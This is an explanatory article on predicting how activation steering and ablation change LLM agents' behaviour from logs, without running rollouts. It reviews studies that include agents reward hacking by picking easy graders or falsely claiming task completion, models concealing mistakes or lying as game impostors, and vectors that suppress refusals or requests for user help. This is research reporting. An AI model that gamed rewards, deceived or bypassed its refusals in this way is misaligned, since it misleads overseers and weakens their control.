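# Estimating the effects of internal interventions on AI agents without running rollouts

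## Agents, internal interventions and the effect to be estimated

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that acts in a loop. It reads an observation, chooses an action such as a web search or a tool call, and reads what the environment returns. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task. An internal intervention changes the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. Researchers use these interventions to make a model refuse more or less often, call tools more often, or ask its user for help less often.

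The direct way to learn what an intervention does to an agent is to run the altered agent on many tasks and record the outcomes. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that running every new agent live uses up budget and can cause irreversible side effects. The alternative is to predict the change from existing data, chiefly logs of the agent from before the intervention. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data gathered by another. The literature on it is large, but no published study appears to have tested its estimators directly on language-model agents under steering or ablation. The evidence comes from studies of parts of the problem, which differ in their interventions, their agents and what they treat as ground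 truth.

### The agent as a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. If oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ is the action, the history is hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and the policy is π(aₜ | hₜ). Liu and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The observation is the current page and the task instruction, the action is a short text such as a search or a click on the purchase button, and the environment returns the next page.

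A trajectory, τ, is the full record of one rollout. Its probability is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities:

p(τ) = p(o₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The π factors come from the agent, and the rest come from its environment, such as the web server, the file system, or the person who answers an email. Liu and colleagues write the environment's factors with hidden states, such as the full contents of a database, which the agent sees only through its observations. Averaging over these states gives the form above because the agent's choices depend only on the history.

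An internal intervention replaces π with a new policy, π′. The rules of the environment don't change, but the intervened agent will reach different histories, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

A language model's action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A tool call of forty tokens therefore contributes forty factors to p(τ), and any reasoning the agent writes before the call contributes more.

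### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoder features

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. The representation that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. Steering adds a chosen direction to it:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the dose. The later layers process x′ in place of x and produce the probabilities for the next token. Researchers commonly find v by collecting two contrasting sets of examples, averaging the activations in each, and subtracting one average from the other. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) did this for readiness to use tools in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to open a tool call, then subtracted the mean activation of the bottom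 group from that of the top group. The same vector can have quite different effects in different places because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the change in output depends on the hidden state the vector is added to and on what the rest of the network then computes.

Ablation removes a direction instead. If u is a vector of length one,

x′ = x − (x·u)u

has no component along u. Researchers also ablate whole parts of a network, and then they must decide what to put in the gap. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes several options, among them zero ablation, mean ablation (the part's average value over a dataset) and resample ablation (its value on some other input, drawn at random).

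Setting a component to zero is not always a neutral intervention. When Chen and colleagues ablated the tool-call direction in Gemma-4-E4B, the share of questions on which the model called a tool rose from 0.37 to 0.90. The model's ordinary activations had a negative component along that direction, so the ablation raised this component to zero and in effect pushed the model towards calling a tool.

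A sparse autoencoder offers a finer set of handles. It is a shallow, wide network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at once. The encoder computes a level for each feature. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of x by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its level. Ideally a feature matches a concept that a person could name, though Jørgensen and Hansen warn that the features need not form a complete list. To hold a feature at a fixed level c, they decode the edited levels and add back the reconstruction error, the part of x that the autoencoder misses. The algebra reduces to

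x′ = x + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's current level and d its decoder direction. Clamping a feature is thus a kind of steering in which the dose varies from token to token, and setting c to zero ablates the feature.

### The target quantity

Let Y(τ) be a number that an evaluator reads off a finished rollout: 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, 1 if it broke a rule, or the money it spent. The quantity to estimate is

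Δ = E[Y(τ′)] − E[Y(τ)]

where τ′ is a rollout of the intervened agent, τ is a rollout of the original agent on the same mix of tasks, and E denotes the average. The log supplies the second term directly, as the mean of Y over the recorded runs. The first term is the hard one.

Δ is meaningful only for a stated dose and scaffold, where the scaffold is the program around the model that describes the tools, runs the loop and feeds back results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested several models at a range of doses, in plain chat and in an agent scaffold with dummy tools. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector that suppresses refusals reached the midpoint of its effect at a dose of about 17 in chat and about 6 in the agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a vector that promotes refusals, the midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent. A dose calibrated in chat is therefore a poor guide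 to the right dose in the agent, and the direction of the error varies by model.

An intervention's effect also depends on which tokens receive it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent act more independently by applying a steering vector while the agent processed its prompt. The same vector had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only during text generation.

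Sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each choice of token, is also part of the definition. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most probable token, so an intervention that shifts the probabilities without changing which token is most probable has no effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding so that any difference between outputs must come from the dose. However, greedy decoding makes effects harder to estimate from logs, because the logs contain only the agent's first choices.

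The number α has no common scale. Across Pinto's models the largest dose ran from 13 to 4,096. A more portable measure is how far the intervention moves the action probabilities, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₐ π′(a | h) ln[π′(a | h) / π(a | h)]

The KL divergence at history h is the average, over the intervened agent's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probabilities under the two policies. It is zero when the policies agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a change of one nat in a log-probability multiplies or divides the probability by e, about 2.7. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) sets the dose α by fixing a KL budget and solving for α, using the approximation that KL grows with the square of the dose. For a small policy network in a gridworld, a toy navigation task, a budget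 of 0.1 produced a measured KL of 0.097. This method calibrates the change at given observations but does not limit how far whole runs will diverge.

An evaluator needs Δ for task success and rule violations as well as for the trait that the vector targets, because steering can have side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma-2 models. It found that the intended effect and the side effects on fluency, ability and safety generally both grew with the dose. The tests used single replies and no agents, but there is little reason to expect agents to differ.

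Even for a single outcome, a net figure can hide how many decisions an intervention made worse. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered the choice a model makes, before any tool runs, between calling a tool, asking a question, answering and declining. In Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but of the 93 initially correct decisions it touched, 52 became incorrect.

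### One-step and closed-loop effects

Suppose an office agent with a file tool and an email tool has to send a customer an invoice. It first opens either the invoice alone or the customer's whole folder, which also contains a confidential contract. It then writes the email, and attaching the contract counts as a violation.

| | Original agent | Intervened agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the whole folder | 0.02 | 0.40 |
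| Attaches the contract, after opening the folder | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Attaches the contract, after opening only the invoice | 0 | 0 |
| Violation rate over whole rollouts | 0.002 | 0.060 |

The one-step effect is the change an intervention makes to the next action's probabilities, with the recorded history held fixed. An evaluator with 1,000 logged runs can compute how much more likely the intervened agent is to attach the contract at the email step of each run. If the change is zero in the about 980 runs where the agent never saw the contract and 0.05 in the other 20, the average is 0.001.

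The closed-loop effect is the change in the outcome of whole rollouts, including the effect of changes in which situations the agent reaches. Here it is 0.058, which is 58 times the log-based average. Nearly all of it depends on the first step, where the intervention makes the agent more likely to take an action that breaks no rule. The log-based average misses this because the log mostly contains situations that the original agent tends to reach, and the modified agent tends to reach different ones. This mismatch is called distribution shift. The log-based average can also overstate the effect. If the mail server strips attachments from outgoing messages, the rate of actual leaks stays at zero even when the intervention has a large one-step effect at the email step.

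Chen and colleagues report both kinds of measurement. At a dose of −2, the log-probability of opening a call to an email tool fell by 22.4 nats on average, which means the probability fell by a factor of about five billion. Each measurement took one forward pass (one run of the text through the network), and no email was sent. This is a one-step effect, and strictly an effect on a single token. The model sometimes starts a tool call later in its reply, so the group generated real replies whenever they needed absolute call rates.

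In their closed-loop experiment with live web search, positive steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on factual questions about obscure subjects from 0.29 to 0.56, with about 1.1 searches per question. Forward passes on the original model's log could have predicted the extra searching but not the accuracy of 0.56, because the original model hardly ever searched and its log would have held almost no search results.

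### What a forward pass supplies and what the log lacks

In off-policy evaluation, often nobody knows the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions. Liu and colleagues treat them as unknown because a log may mix several models, prompts and versions. But someone who studies an internal intervention and has the model's weights can run the recorded text through the model twice, with the intervention off and then on, to get the probability of every logged token under both agents. Each run needs only one pass over the whole text, because a token's representation never depends on the tokens after it.

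The results are exact apart from numerical differences between the software that produced the log and the software that recomputes it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* measures this kind of drift with a run at dose zero. The log must also preserve the exact tokens, including the reasoning, and the evaluator must apply the original sampling settings to the probabilities.

Models store intermediate results for earlier text and reuse them. If those results were stored without the intervention, the computed probabilities would be those of an agent steered only on the later text. Pinto avoids this by recomputing the entire stored history at every turn.

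Exact probabilities are valuable because of what happens when one trajectory probability is divided by the other. The environment factors cancel:

p′(τ) / p(τ) = ∏ₜ [π′(aₜ | hₜ) / π(aₜ | hₜ)]

An evaluator can thus compute, without knowing how the environment works, the ratio of each logged run's probability under the intervened agent to its probability under the original. This ratio is the importance weight. In the invoice example, a run that ends in a leak has weight (0.40/0.02) × (0.15/0.10) = 30. A log of 1,000 runs should contain about two leaks, which gives an estimated leak rate of 2 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.06 for the intervened agent. This is the correct rate, but the estimate rests on only two runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used such ratios between a steered model and its original, for single replies without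 tools. Correcting each decision separately would not be enough because, as Poupart and colleagues note, a per-decision ratio adjusts for the change in actions at the logged observations but not for the change in which states the agent visits.

A forward pass cannot show how the environment would respond to an action that appears in no logged run. If the original agent had never opened the customer's folder, the logs would not show that it contained a contract. The evaluator could compute precisely how likely the intervened agent is to open the folder, but would not know what happens after that.

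### Five routes to an estimate

The available methods differ mainly in how they deal with that gap.

| Route | What it needs | What it yields | New steps in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes on logged states | Weights, the intervention, the exact logged text | The one-step effect | None |
| Reweighting | The same, plus the outcome of each run and the original sampling settings | The closed-loop effect, if the log covers what the intervened agent does | None |
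| Value estimates | Logged outcomes and a model fitted to predict the outcome from a history and an action | The closed-loop effect, with the fitted model's errors | None |
| Replay | Saved environment states that the evaluator can restore | Real continuations from chosen points | Every step after the restored point |
| Simulation | A hand-built or learned stand-in for the environment | The closed-loop effect inside the stand-in | None once the stand-in exists, but every simulated step costs computation |

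The two classical families of methods are reweighting and value estimates. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that reweighting is unbiased, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Value estimates avoid reweighting's long product of ratios, but Liu and colleagues observe that the bias in these estimates compounds when the new policy differs much from the old one.

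Replay is less familiar in this literature, which developed around robots and other physical systems. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that work on language-model agents inherited a constraint from those settings, where an evaluator cannot return to an earlier moment and can only predict what a different action would have done. With a file system or a test website, the evaluator can often restore an earlier state, try that action and observe the result.

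Replay still requires running the steps that follow the intervention. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which studies when to step in during an agent's run, counts every step after a rollback as overhead. Going back to step 20 of a 30-step run takes about ten new steps, if the new continuation is as long as the old one. If an intervention changes the agent's first action, replay saves nothing over a fresh rollout.

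## What real rollouts of steered agents have shown

An evaluator needs real runs of the altered agent to check an estimate made from logs. A few researchers have run steered agents in bulk and published the results. Most of the agents were small open models. Some of the environments hardly responded to what the agent did, so the measurements often capture only part of the closed-loop effect.

### Steering an agent toward autonomy

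Yap compared 36 versions of one agent, the original and 35 steered ones, all built on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each version attempted the same 50 scenarios once, for a total of 1,800 rollouts. The agent had at most five turns and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask its user for help.

The steering vectors targeted five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it, and recorded the levels of a sparse autoencoder's features on both. Yap then fitted a linear probe, which gives each feature j a weight wⱼ so that the weighted sum of the levels tells the two kinds of prompt apart. The steering vector adds up the features' decoder directions dⱼ with the same weights:

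v = Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ

Most of the original agent's tool calls (78%) were requests for help. At a dose of 2, the autonomy vector cut these requests from 1.04 per scenario to 0.12 and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other calls was 1.01 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.43. The interval is wide because each version ran only 50 times.

The steered agent also used 48% of its tool calls to run code, while the original agent used none of its 67. A log of the original agent's calls would therefore contain no example of what running code leads to.

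Yap measured each vector's effect on all five traits and found that no vector had its largest effect on its own trait. All five mainly made the agent less likely to ask its user for help. Yet the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086 between any two. Someone who looked only at the vectors would have expected five separate effects, although the comparison is rough because most of the vectors apply at different layers.

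The evidence for a single axis is stronger for some vectors than for others. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked for help, so an agent that stopped calling tools entirely also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure (1.29 standard deviations) but raised the number of other tool calls by only about 0.25 standard deviations. The other three vectors raised that number by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations, which is better evidence of a general readiness to act.

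A probe's accuracy did not predict how its vector would affect the agent. The probes for risk and tool use read the same layer and fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). The tool-use vector made the agent act more, while the risk vector only suppressed its requests for help.

All 1,800 rollouts took about 12 hours on one GPU. For agents like this one, saving compute alone is little reason to estimate the effects of steering instead of running rollouts.

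### Dose-response curves in chat and in an agent

Yap tried the autonomy vector at five doses, which is too few to trace how its effect grows. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, a preprint from July, asked whether vectors that change how often a model refuses requests in chat work equally well in an agent. The agent used ReAct, a common format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before it continues. Pinto summed up each comparison as a ratio:

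T = (change in refusal rate in the agent) / (change in refusal rate in chat)

For vectors that suppress refusals, tested on about 200 requests per model, T ranged from 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B. In August, Pinto replaced the preprint with a revised version, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, which argues that T is the wrong summary because its value depends on the dose.

For the revision, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the refusal rates in each setting. The curve has four parameters: a lower plateau, an upper plateau, a steepness and a midpoint. The midpoint is the half-effect dose, at which the response is halfway between the plateaus. The fits used 137,600 rollouts, including control runs with random vectors of the same length. They covered six models and eight combinations of model and steering direction (towards more or fewer refusals).

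In Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect dose of a vector that promotes refusals was 33.008 in chat and 20.640 in the agent. The difference was −12.368 (95% interval −13.726 to −10.876), so the agent needed 37% less steering for half the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the half-effect dose was 21% higher in the agent than in chat. Scaling Llama's chat dose by the ratio found in Qwen would have predicted about half the dose the agent actually needed.

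Two invented curves illustrate the problem with T. Suppose the effect of a dose α is α⁴/(α⁴ + m⁴), where m, the dose that gives half the maximum effect, is 30 in chat and 20 in the agent.

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.9% | 24.0% | 4.1 |
| 25 | 32.5% | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| 40 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 1.2 |
| 60 | 94.1% | 98.8% | 1.05 |

T falls from 4.1 to almost 1 as the dose rises, even though the curves stay the same, because both settings approach the same ceiling. Comparing effects at a low dose is similarly misleading in Pinto's data. The Llama agent needs a dose only about a fifth higher than chat does to reach half the effect of the refusal-promoting vector. But at a dose of 4, the vector had only 5.7% as much effect in the agent as in chat, which makes it look as if it barely works in the agent.

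Sometimes the ratio T does not even show whether the half-effect dose rose or fell. Pinto compared values of T from Llama, where the dose rose, with values from combinations where it fell. The intervals overlapped in 9 of the 80 comparisons, so T did not separate the two cases there.

The half-effect dose is also an incomplete summary. Pinto tested whether the agent's curve is the chat curve shifted sideways and rejected that hypothesis, so the shift at half the effect may differ from the shift at a quarter or three quarters. An evaluator interested in a particular dose therefore needs the whole curve.

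The finding that models shift in opposite directions rests on one model, Llama. Llama showed the only upward shift among the six combinations that passed Pinto's checks, and the interval for that shift includes zero under a stricter rule for dropping the strongest doses. Pinto excluded the other two combinations because they failed a test that compares the real vector with random ones at high doses. The models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the tools were dummies. The chat prompt also contained an instruction favoring compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so part of each shift may come from that difference.

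Pinto also tried to predict the shift without running the agent, a rare direct test of the idea. The predictor used forward passes to measure how strongly the vector pushes a model towards refusing or complying before it has written anything. On four models, its predictions were off by 0.28 dose units on average, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift. Pinto then recorded a prediction for a new model family before running it, and the prediction failed. The earlier fit had also depended on one choice of scale, and four cases were too few to reveal the problem.

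Older data could not have replaced the new runs. Pinto checked all 349,843 rollouts logged for the July preprint and found 25 combinations of model, steering direction and layer that had doses in both settings. Only one of them had enough well-spread doses to estimate a midpoint in each setting.

### Environments that respond to the agent

Neither Yap nor Pinto ran a full closed loop. Yap prepared the tool replies in advance, so the agent's choices could affect which reply it read next but had no lasting effect. Pinto's dummy tools returned fixed values, so steering could not lead the agent to new information. Other researchers have steered agents whose actions change what happens later.

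In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They modified ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, by adding actions such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. Their agents were language models fine-tuned on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They steered the agents by subtracting a direction that separates the activations of the harmless and reward-hacking models.

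In three Qwen agents trained on mixtures, constant steering at a dose of 0.25 reduced the score earned without real success by 0.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points. Wilhelm and Kao present these as selected results, and their table omits the number of episodes and confidence intervals. Steering only when a monitor crossed a threshold worked less consistently. The experiment shows that the steering direction can influence behavior in real rollouts, but it gives little basis for checking how accurate an estimate is.

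The same experiments show that ranking agents by their activations can put them in the wrong order. The Qwen agent trained only on reward hacking had the highest average reading on the reward-hack monitor, 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but took an exploiting action in just 2% of steps. An agent trained on a mixture had a reading of 0.89 but took one in 45% of steps.

Other players add a further difficulty. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, took an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B either admitted or concealed a mistake. They then applied it in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players, called crewmates. Two selective methods adjusted only those tokens that fell on the dishonest side of a threshold. If u is the honesty direction (with length one),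 ρ = x·u is a token's position along it and m is the threshold, the first method moves the token to a target position s:

x′ = x + (s − ρ)u whenever ρ < m

The second method reflects the token across the threshold, so tokens further on the dishonest side move further.

Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the first method and to 80% with the second. To predict this from logs, an evaluator would need to know how much more often the steered impostors tell the truth and how the crewmates react when they do. Steering may also have raised the crewmates' win rate by making the impostors play worse in other ways.

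The most thorough closed-loop measurements come from robots. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of a small neural network that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals. At every step, a second network chose a multiplier and an offset for a few sparse autoencoder features. The edits changed the robots' thrust, which changed their positions and therefore what they observed next.

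Das and colleagues tested each new behavior in 1,000 simulated settings. When the robots had to follow set velocities, activation editing reduced the average error from 0.322 to 0.085 meters per second, while the share of flights without a collision stayed at about 99%. Steering along a single feature direction at a fixed strength reduced the error to 0.305. When the robots had to avoid cameras, activation editing cut the number of sightings per episode from about 3,597 to 1,151. The researchers attribute the large changes to small edits that add up over a flight. The network that makes the edits learned them by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, so the method needs rollouts for training.

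The five experiments differ in how much of the world the agent could affect:

| Study | Agent | What its actions could change | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yap | Qwen, 35 billion parameters | Which prepared reply came next | Tool calls |
| Pinto | Six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters | Only its own transcript | Refusals |
| Wilhelm and Kao | Fine-tuned Qwen models | The state of a text game | Score gained by exploits |
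| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | The game and the other players' behavior | Wins |
| Das and colleagues | A control network for eight quadrotors | The positions of all the robots | Accuracy, sightings and collisions |

The last three settings are harder tests for an estimator of closed-loop effects. An estimator could match Pinto's results and still fail in an environment where a changed action leads to a new state.

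### Why the effects are hard to predict

Increasing the dose can reverse the direction of a behavioral change. With Yap's tool-use vector, the agent called no tool in 38% of scenarios without steering, 52% at a dose of 1, 58% at a dose of 2, and 26% at a dose of 3. At a dose of 3, the agent averaged more than four tool calls per scenario, and 88% of them were web searches. An evaluator who extrapolated from the first two doses would have expected the agent to mostly stop using tools.

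Behavior can also change so abruptly that widely spaced doses don't show where the change happens. When Pinto suppressed refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate fell from 72% at a dose of 4 to zero at a dose of 8, both in chat and in the agent.

Strong enough doses destroy the agent's ability to write sensible text, and this can count as success on a simple outcome measure. With Yap's autonomy vector at a dose of 5, the agent called no tools in any of the 50 scenarios. It also never asked its user for help, so it was scored as fully autonomous. One of the combinations Pinto excluded was OLMo-2-7B at a dose of 43, where none of the 200 chat replies and only two of the agent's replies were coherent.

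Coherence can also decline slowly over a run. Herbster and colleagues steered a model towards compassion in 40 conversations of ten turns each. Adding the same vector to every token made the text less coherent and more repetitive as the conversation went on, while the selective methods preserved coherence throughout. One-step effects measured on the original model's logs would miss much of this decline, because those logs don't contain the steered model's repetitive text.

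An intervention's effect on the targeted behavior can be a poor guide to its effects on other behavior, as the robot experiments show. When Das and colleagues used only offsets, without the multipliers in their full method, the robots avoided the cameras almost as well, with 1,261 sightings per episode compared with 1,151 for the full method. But only 45.8% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 96.5% for the full method. Someone who estimated only camera exposure would have judged the two versions nearly equivalent.

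The scaffold matters even before the agent has used a tool. In the July preprint, Pinto added the parts of the scaffold to Qwen2.5-7B's prompt one at a time. The text describing the ReAct format accounted for essentially all of the increase in T between chat and agent, and the loop of real tool results added nothing measurable. Steering only until the first tool result reproduced 42.0 percentage points of the 47.5-point full effect, while steering only after that result had no effect.

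This fits Yap's finding that steering only the generated text had no detectable effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same restriction weakened the effect of steering but did not eliminate it. When a prompt told the model to deceive, Herbster and colleagues' first selective method raised honesty from 24 to 77 points out of 100 when it steered all tokens, and to 42 when it steered only the response. An evaluator who runs forward passes therefore needs to steer exactly the tokens that the deployed system will steer.

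The kind of intervention may also matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the refusal direction had about the same effect in the agent as in chat (T = 0.93), while steering against it had 1.5 times its effect in chat. But ablation was the stronger intervention, changing the refusal rate in chat by 56.0 points, compared with 32.3 for steering. T depends on strength, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the kind of intervention also affects it.

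Dependence on the scaffold is less of a problem for predictions from an agent's own logs than for predictions from chat, because the logged text already contains the scaffold, which therefore influences every forward pass over that text.

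## Testing the next action at logged states

The estimate that takes the fewest resources needs no environment. An evaluator compares the next action's probabilities with and without the intervention at recorded histories. In this teacher-forced test, the model reads the recorded tokens at every position, even where it would have written something else. The test measures the one-step effect and is useful for sorting interventions, but it can badly misjudge a safety benefit over whole runs.

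### How to run the test

1. Collect decision points from the agent's logs, with their exact tokens. Chat prompts are a poor substitute, because the same dose can have a different effect in chat, as Pinto found.
2. Run each history through the original model and record the probabilities of the next action.
3. Run it again with the intervention at the intended dose, on the same tokens that the deployed system would steer.
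4. Repeat the third step with a dose of zero, with random directions of the same length, and with the direction reversed. If random directions have the same effect, the effect is not specific to the vector.

When the agent chooses from a short menu, the evaluator can write out every option, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Here is an invented example:

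| Next action | Original agent | Intervened agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ask the user | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Send the email | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The KL divergence is 0.23 nats, and the probability of sending the email rises by 25 percentage points. How often the choice changes depends on how the agent picks its actions. A greedy agent would still search the web. For an agent that samples, the natural measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Here it is 0.25, so the agents with and without the intervention must choose differently at least a quarter of the time, however closely the evaluator matches their random draws.

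A safety evaluator should look at the probabilities of dangerous actions separately, because an average can hide changes in them. If an intervention raises the probability of deleting a database from 0.0001 to 0.01, the action becomes a hundred times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats and a greedy agent still chooses the same action.

When the agent writes free text, the evaluator can't list every possible action, but can compute a KL divergence at each token of the logged action and add them up. Because the logged tokens come from the original agent, this sum estimates the divergence with the two agents' roles exchanged, which gives little weight to actions the original agent rarely takes. In the database example, the exchanged divergence would be 0.009 nats instead of 0.036.

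Recording probabilities is better than sampling one reply from each agent. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B towards short-sighted choices and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it preferred "the latter option", but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that point. In the original model, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens, so the steering had an effect that the reply didn't show.

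The same experiments show a weakness of menus. Pres and colleagues also steered the model to accept changes to its own programming. It agreed to a change of tone when the prompt listed yes and no as options, but not when the same request came without them. An evaluator who scores a fixed menu should therefore check a sample of histories by letting the model write its action freely.

### The gradient shortcut for many ablations

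An exact test of one ablation takes one extra forward pass per history. Testing 10,000 features on 1,000 histories would take ten million passes. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the ablations on a history at once. Let M be a score computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of opening an email tool call. If an ablation changes an activation a by δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

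where ∇M is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every component. For a sparse autoencoder feature, δ is simply −zd, so each further estimate costs only a dot product.

The shortcut treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose the model's attention to an earlier token follows a logistic curve, and an ablation moves the input to that curve from 5 to −3. Attention falls from 0.993 to 0.047, a drop of 0.95. But the curve is almost flat at 5 (its slope is 0.0066), so the shortcut predicts a drop of about 0.05. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as a source of missed effects and reduces the problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the steps after them.

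The shortcut can also overestimate an effect that levels off as the change grows. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and exact effects for the connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the shortcut on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The average error on the five components with the largest true effects ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In one case the shortcut underestimated an attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

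Most of the error came from the way later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang therefore added the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. This takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. The extra term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, though the error on factual recall remained between 36% and 66%. In the other combination, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change was too large for the approximation. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%.

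A high ratio of the added term to the first estimate also signals that the first estimate may be unreliable. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with a high ratio gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, using 28% of the compute.

Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. This can work because many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured a representative sample of components and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their budget to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The sample has to be representative, because a shift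 based on the errors of the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Corrections learned on earlier prompts are riskier. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on another task with Qwen2.5-7B. All these comparisons used the exact effect on the next token as ground truth, so even a perfect correction would recover only the one-step effect.

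Steering is a harder case for the shortcut because it can change activations by very large amounts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied a vector that makes Qwen put verbs in the past tense and one that makes Llama translate into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without the task. When scaled to the length of that difference, they had little effect.

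The first-order estimate grows in proportion to the dose, but the second-order term grows with the square of the dose, so if the second-order term is 1% of the estimate at the natural length, it is 77% at 77 times that length. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. But an evaluator with only a few vectors to test can run exact forward passes and doesn't need the first-order estimate.

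### Leaving a wrong action and reaching the right one

Even with exact probabilities, the evaluator needs to know the right action at each logged step to tell whether a changed choice is an improvement. Li and Li took their questions from When2Call, a benchmark that labels each question with the correct choice among the four actions (call a tool, ask, answer or decline). They scored the actions by teacher forcing.

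Their method steers selectively. A small classifier reads the model's activations, predicts which kind of mistake the model is about to make, and applies a vector meant to correct that mistake. On the test set of 548 questions, the classifier triggered steering on 200 of Phi-3.5-mini's wrong decisions and 93 of its correct ones:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
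| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Correct | Correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The net gain of 55 is the 107 repaired decisions minus the 52 broken ones. It excludes the 46 cases in which the model moved from one wrong action to another, which make up 30% of the cases in which it left its original mistake. Such moves can occur because there are four possible actions. If there were only two, every move away from the wrong action would be a repair.

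Li and Li illustrate this with three requests about flights. In each, steering makes the model ask for more information instead of calling a tool. Asking is correct if the user has not given a departure city. If no available tool can answer the question, the model should decline, so both asking and calling the tool are wrong. If the user has already supplied everything the tool needs, calling the tool was correct and steering introduces an error.

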